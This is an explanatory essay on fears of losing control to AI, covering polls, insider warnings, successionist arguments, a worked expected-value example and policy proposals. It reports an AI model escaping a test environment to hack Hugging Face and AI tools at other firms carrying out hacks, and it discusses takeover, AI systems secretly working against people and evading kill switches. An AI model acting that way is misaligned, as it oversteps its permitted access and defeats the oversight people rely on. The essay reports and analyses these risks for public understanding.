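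AI systems have already done serious things their makers did not intend. In July 2026, a model OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged hacks by their own AI tools. The companies could still retrain or withdraw these systems afterwards, but people who fear losing control worry about systems capable enough to prevent that.

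### How common the fear is

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% said so in February and 2% said it was advancing too slowly. In the Associated Press-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times reported in October, the figures were 64% and 8%. The share who said "too fast" hardly changed, although several AI researchers had issued alarming public warnings between the two polls. The comparison is rough because 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, and hardly anyone can have given that answer in the later poll.

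People can want AI to slow down for reasons other than a fear of losing control. A truck driver from Minnesota quoted in the October report worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks, though he also brought up the film *Terminator*. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans want to slow AI's development but not end it.

People are more evenly divided on questions about extinction. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% of Americans were concerned that a technology would end the human race, and 45% were not. Among people who had ever worked in the technology industry, the figures were 43% and 51%, so experience of the industry seems to make little difference. The question did not mention AI, and some respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons. In the Quinnipiac poll, however, 73%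 were concerned that AI might threaten human survival.

*Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an older survey that found much less worry. Most of the 402 Americans surveyed disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". But the researchers collected their data in June 2023, when AI systems could do far less, and recruited through Prolific, the online panel whose members see less risk in AI than other Americans do.

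### Warnings from inside the companies

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. In posts that CBS News quotes, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake. People at Anthropic had, in his view, but they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they felt they had to get there first.

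Hours later Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science research at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* reports, however, that he thought the risk from present models was low. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help.

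Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement that nobody can check against a record of earlier cases. Coxon gave up his job, which is good evidence that he is sincere, though he could still be wrong. Their warnings matter mainly because both men have seen how the companies work, and because Hubinger's admission that there was no plan does not depend on his estimate of the odds.

In November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of unrestricted self-improvement, or of a machine a thousand times more capable than they are, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He thought it lazy to treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to build it safely, and he said people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by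 Common Dreams, pointed out that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or that governments should make it do so.

Some critics reject the whole debate. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, argued in Prospect that building rules around "a future fantasy" would distract from the power AI companies already have. According to the article, enthusiasts and alarmists both advertise how awesome the technology is. Successionists and people who fear losing control do both expect machines to surpass humans. But the July hack really happened, and a law requiring companies to report such incidents would help with both present and future dangers.

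### Facts and values

People may disagree about a machine takeover because they disagree about the facts, such as whether the machines would be conscious or kind and whether anyone could have controlled them. Even people who agree on these facts may disagree about whether it matters that humans shape the future.

In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), the economist Robin Hanson wants people to free their artificial descendants to choose what they will become. He thinks fear has held back nuclear energy and genetic engineering, and that a bolder world would have been better overall despite a few more accidents. Richard Sutton has gone further. He asked an audience whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed everyone, as quoted in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone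 Dies*.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book, oppose building superintelligence, but they don't object to every future shaped by something other than humans. In *Losing the Future*, on the same website, they argue that consciousness and happiness will probably survive into the distant future only if something powerful wants them to. Humans would presumably choose a future with happy people who care about each other. A machine that did not want this for its own sake would have little reason to produce it. They therefore worry about a universe in which nobody is happy, as well as about machines killing people.

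Daniel Faggella, who wants a worthy successor, also fears an unworthy one, such as a powerful machine with no inner life. He told a reporter who covered his San Francisco meeting that the group, if anything, favored slowing AI down to make sure it was heading in the right direction. He has also argued for international governance of advanced AI.

Some people would object even if the facts were better. *Why I Am Not a Successionist* says its author would not let anyone replace her family with other people, however much smarter, kinder and happier they were. But she could accept very gradual change if each generation endorsed the next.

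| Does human control matter for its own sake? | Would AI successors probably be good? | Resulting attitude | Who comes closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Glad to let go | Hanson, Sutton |
| No | Not unless people take great care | Wants a successor but fears a bad one | Faggella |
| Yes | Yes | Would refuse even a good successor | *Why I Am Not a Successionist*, which rejects replacement by kinder beings |
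| Yes | No | Objects on both grounds | Wang and Dario Amodei, judging by their public statements |

Hubinger and Coxon could belong in several of these rows, because they warned that everyone might die, which almost anyone who values human lives would consider terrible. Evidence that machines could be conscious and kind might move Faggella into the first row, but it would not move Amodei, who has said that self-government matters even if a machine would govern better.

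For decisions about AI over the next few years, the factual disagreement about what a superintelligence would be like matters more than the disagreement about long-run goals. Faggella and Wang want different things in the long run, but both have reason to stop a company from releasing a superintelligence that nobody understands. Hanson and Sutton are much less worried about what such a system would be like.

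### A worked example

The expected loss from losing control depends heavily on what the successors are like. If a future that humans steer is worth 100, a future under AI successors is worth *S*, and the chance of losing control to them is 20%, the expected loss is 0.2 × (100 − *S*).

| Worth of the successors' future | Expected result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Loss of 20 |
| 45 | Loss of 11 |
| 90 | Loss of 2 |
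| 150 | Gain of 10 |

The figure of 45 allows for doubt about consciousness. Suppose someone thinks that conscious successors would be worth 150 and unconscious ones nothing, but sees only a 30% chance that they would be conscious, so that their expected worth is 0.3 × 150, or 45. This person thinks conscious machines would make a better future than humans would, yet still expects to lose more than half as much as someone who thinks machines are worthless. They would have to be two-thirds sure that the machines were conscious to break even.

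The numbers are invented, and the sum leaves out the people alive today. If losing control killed everyone, a 20% chance of it would mean 1.6 billion expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people. The gain of 10 in the bottom row would go to machines, not to the people who died.

The calculation also leaves out consent. A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient just because the odds are good, and here a few companies would be taking the risk on behalf of everyone else. Finally, the calculation treats a mistake as an ordinary loss, but if the machines turned out not to be conscious, there might be nobody left to correct it.

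### When an unaligned AI might be a good successor

In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether people could be glad to see an AI flourish if it did not share their aims. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. On a scale where extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 100, that gamble is worth 90, so a good successor must be worth more than 90.

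He guessed that letting an unaligned AI flourish would recover about a quarter of the value lost by failing to align it. In the example above, that makes *S* about 25 and the expected loss 15. But he thought further reflection could lower his estimate to zero or raise it above 90%, so the loss could be anywhere from less than 2 to 20, a range that covers most of the gap between the two sides.

Christiano also distinguishes whether an AI deserves moral concern from whether its aims are good, two questions that sympathetic people tend to confuse. A tiger can suffer, and it is wrong to torment it, but that is no reason to let it eat people. Likewise, someone could care about the welfare of a conscious AI without being happy to let it do whatever it liked with the universe.

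He thinks the comparison between AI and children encourages this confusion. People might just as well compare AI systems to companies, and imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the galaxy in pursuit of something like profit. He doesn't think either comparison is accurate. He also worries that developers will be able to make AI systems seem so sympathetic that anyone who doubts them looks like a monster. Anil Seth, a consciousness researcher, told Prospect that when a machine uses language well, people are already inclined to see consciousness that isn't there.

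If AI systems do deserve moral concern, protecting people from them becomes harder. Bradley and Saad (2024) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that it would be extremely difficult to avoid both unleashing dangerous AI systems and mistreating them. Engineers might want to switch a system off at the first sign of trouble, retrain it to want something else, or test it with elaborate deceptions. Doing any of this to a person would be seriously wrong. This is a good reason not to build such systems until people know how to treat them, whichever danger seems worse.

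Christiano argues that some unaligned AIs would be good successors, using a deliberately strange example. Suppose people simulated a planet until intelligent life evolved there, then showed the simulated beings the real world and gave them control of it. If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own world and receive another, and none would have to risk extinction by building an AI it might fail to align. Selfish civilisations could accept a world without giving one away, so people would first test whether the simulated beings would be equally generous to others.

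He admits this is a hopelessly impractical way to build an AI. One reader objected that predicting how the simulated beings would behave might be as hard as alignment. At most, the example shows that an AI could be a good successor without trying to do what humans want. It gives no reason to expect this of the systems companies are training now.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* is more hopeful about ordinary systems. It argues that people who expect an unaligned future to be worthless are often picturing an AI that wants only paperclips. Real systems might be at least as conscious as humans, and it is unclear whether aligning them would increase total well-being. The essay still finds alignment clearly valuable for anyone who cares about people alive today, since aligned systems would probably protect them. The criticism of the paperclip picture is fair, because systems trained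 on human writing may well want something richer, but it does not address Christiano's automated company.

Christiano would still prefer an aligned AI, because it would let people keep thinking before they did anything irreversible. Using the figures from the worked example, if people kept control until they found out whether machines were conscious, and handed over the future only if the machines were, the expected value would be 0.3 × 150 + 0.7 × 100, or 115, compared with 45 for handing it over now.

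A successionist might reply that humans would never give up control, whatever they found out. The future would then be worth 100, still much more than 45. Someone would have a reason to hurry only if they believed humans would never step aside and were more than two-thirds sure that machines would be conscious. Waiting also delays the medical and scientific advances that AI could bring, but this loss would have to be very large to change the result.

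### Carlsmith on trust and control

Carlsmith takes the danger from AI seriously but is uneasy about what some people conclude from it. In the lecture, he describes an outlook he calls deep atheism, a distrust of both nature and intelligence. Nature doesn't care what happens to anyone, and a more intelligent mind may just be better at getting what it already wants. Competition can't be trusted either, because whoever gives up something good for power is more likely to win. People who trust none of these things can easily conclude that the future will be good only if they control it themselves.

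The same reasoning can give people grounds to fear each other. A libertarian and a utilitarian (someone who wants the greatest total well-being) may agree on many practical choices today, but if each could rearrange every atom in the universe, they would probably produce utterly different worlds. By this standard, a person could regard even their mother as a threat if she became superintelligent, because her values would not exactly match theirs.

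Hanson has accused people who worry about AI of treating it as an alien "other" and of wanting too much control over the values of the future. In the summary of his essay series, Carlsmith finds parts of this accusation implausible but thinks it points to something real. He suggests learning from how people with different values already live together, such as through tolerance, respect for each other's boundaries and a balance of power. These practices offer an alternative to putting machines or a small group of humans in charge of everything.

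Treating machine minds with tolerance and gentleness would not guarantee safety. Carlsmith mentions Timothy Treadwell, the subject of Werner Herzog's film *Grizzly Man*, who tried to live gently among bears until one of them ate him. Tolerance works between people partly because neither side can easily destroy the other, but a superintelligence might be able to destroy us easily. So even someone who would happily share the world with very different minds can reasonably fear being killed or permanently ruled by them.

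Carlsmith also warns that philosophy can distract people from the practical problem. Christians, environmentalists and people with no interest in philosophy can all want AI systems not to kill everyone, and whether a particular system would do so is mostly a technical question.

### The effect on safety policy

Indifference to human control can obstruct safety policy even if few people feel it. Jasmine Sun told 80,000 Hours that it is very hard to make progress on policy when influential people do not even agree that humans should stay in charge of their governments. She also pointed out that very few people have the skills to build the most advanced systems, so their personal beliefs can influence decisions that affect everyone. But successionists do not all want the same policies. Faggella, like many safety campaigners, wants to slow AI down.

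The heads of the leading companies say they want humans to stay in control, and Amodei and Sam Altman have both spoken against a handover. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?*, Anthropic warned in June 2026 that full recursive self-improvement might make humans more likely to lose control. Anthropic has since said it does not expect that Claude could safely build one advanced model after another without meaningful human supervision. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for "extreme caution".

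As evidence of what Meta had done, Wang said that the company had delayed the launch of its Muse model for months as part of its work on safety, TheWrap reports. He added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted every laboratory to devote most of its computing power to serving customers instead of to recursive self-improvement. A company gives something up when it delays a model, so the delay is better evidence than a statement of principle, but it does not show how anyone would control a superintelligence.

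In December 2026 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz claimed that the AI laboratories have no plan that avoids handing control to machines. He thinks most of their leaders know the public does not want this, so they speak of democratic control without explaining how people would keep control of machines far more capable than themselves. In his view, every alternative he has seen, except not building superintelligence, would either lead to something worse or soon fall apart.

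Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, has proposed that people use aligned AI systems to monitor other AI systems and keep them too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz objects that this would work only if somebody limited the speed of AI progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to do that. Hubinger's admission and Wang's doubts about control both support Mowshowitz, though some companies may have unpublished plans. A company that can't explain how people would overrule a superintelligence can't credibly promise that they will.

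Even a sincere promise of human control can give people little protection. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* summarises the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's distinction between a decision handoff, in which AI systems make the decisions, and a trust handoff, in which they could do people great harm and people rely on them not to. Ministers might sign every order while AI systems ran the army's computers, wrote the advice and checked each other's work. Humans would still officially decide everything, but they could not protect themselves if the systems turned against them.

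Kokotajlo (2026), in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, thinks companies and politicians could plausibly reach this point before the evidence had ruled out that AI systems were secretly working against them. A useful safety rule would therefore have to cover who makes the final decision and also ensure that people can find out what the systems are doing and can still manage without them. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, has called for companies to report to the government how much of their AI research they have automated.

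The US Congress is considering stronger measures. One is the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill that CBS News says would let Congress switch off AI models that threaten the public. A switch is useful only if the system can't stop people from using it, so this law would offer little protection against the kind of superintelligence Hubinger fears. Another bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would outlaw such systems and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place, according to Common Dreams.

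Successionists could reasonably disagree about the bill's pause and its permanent ban. Faggella has good reason to support a pause, because it would give researchers time to learn what makes a mind conscious before anyone built a successor. But a permanent ban would stop worthy successors along with unworthy ones. Hanson, who thinks people have already restrained too many technologies, would probably oppose both.
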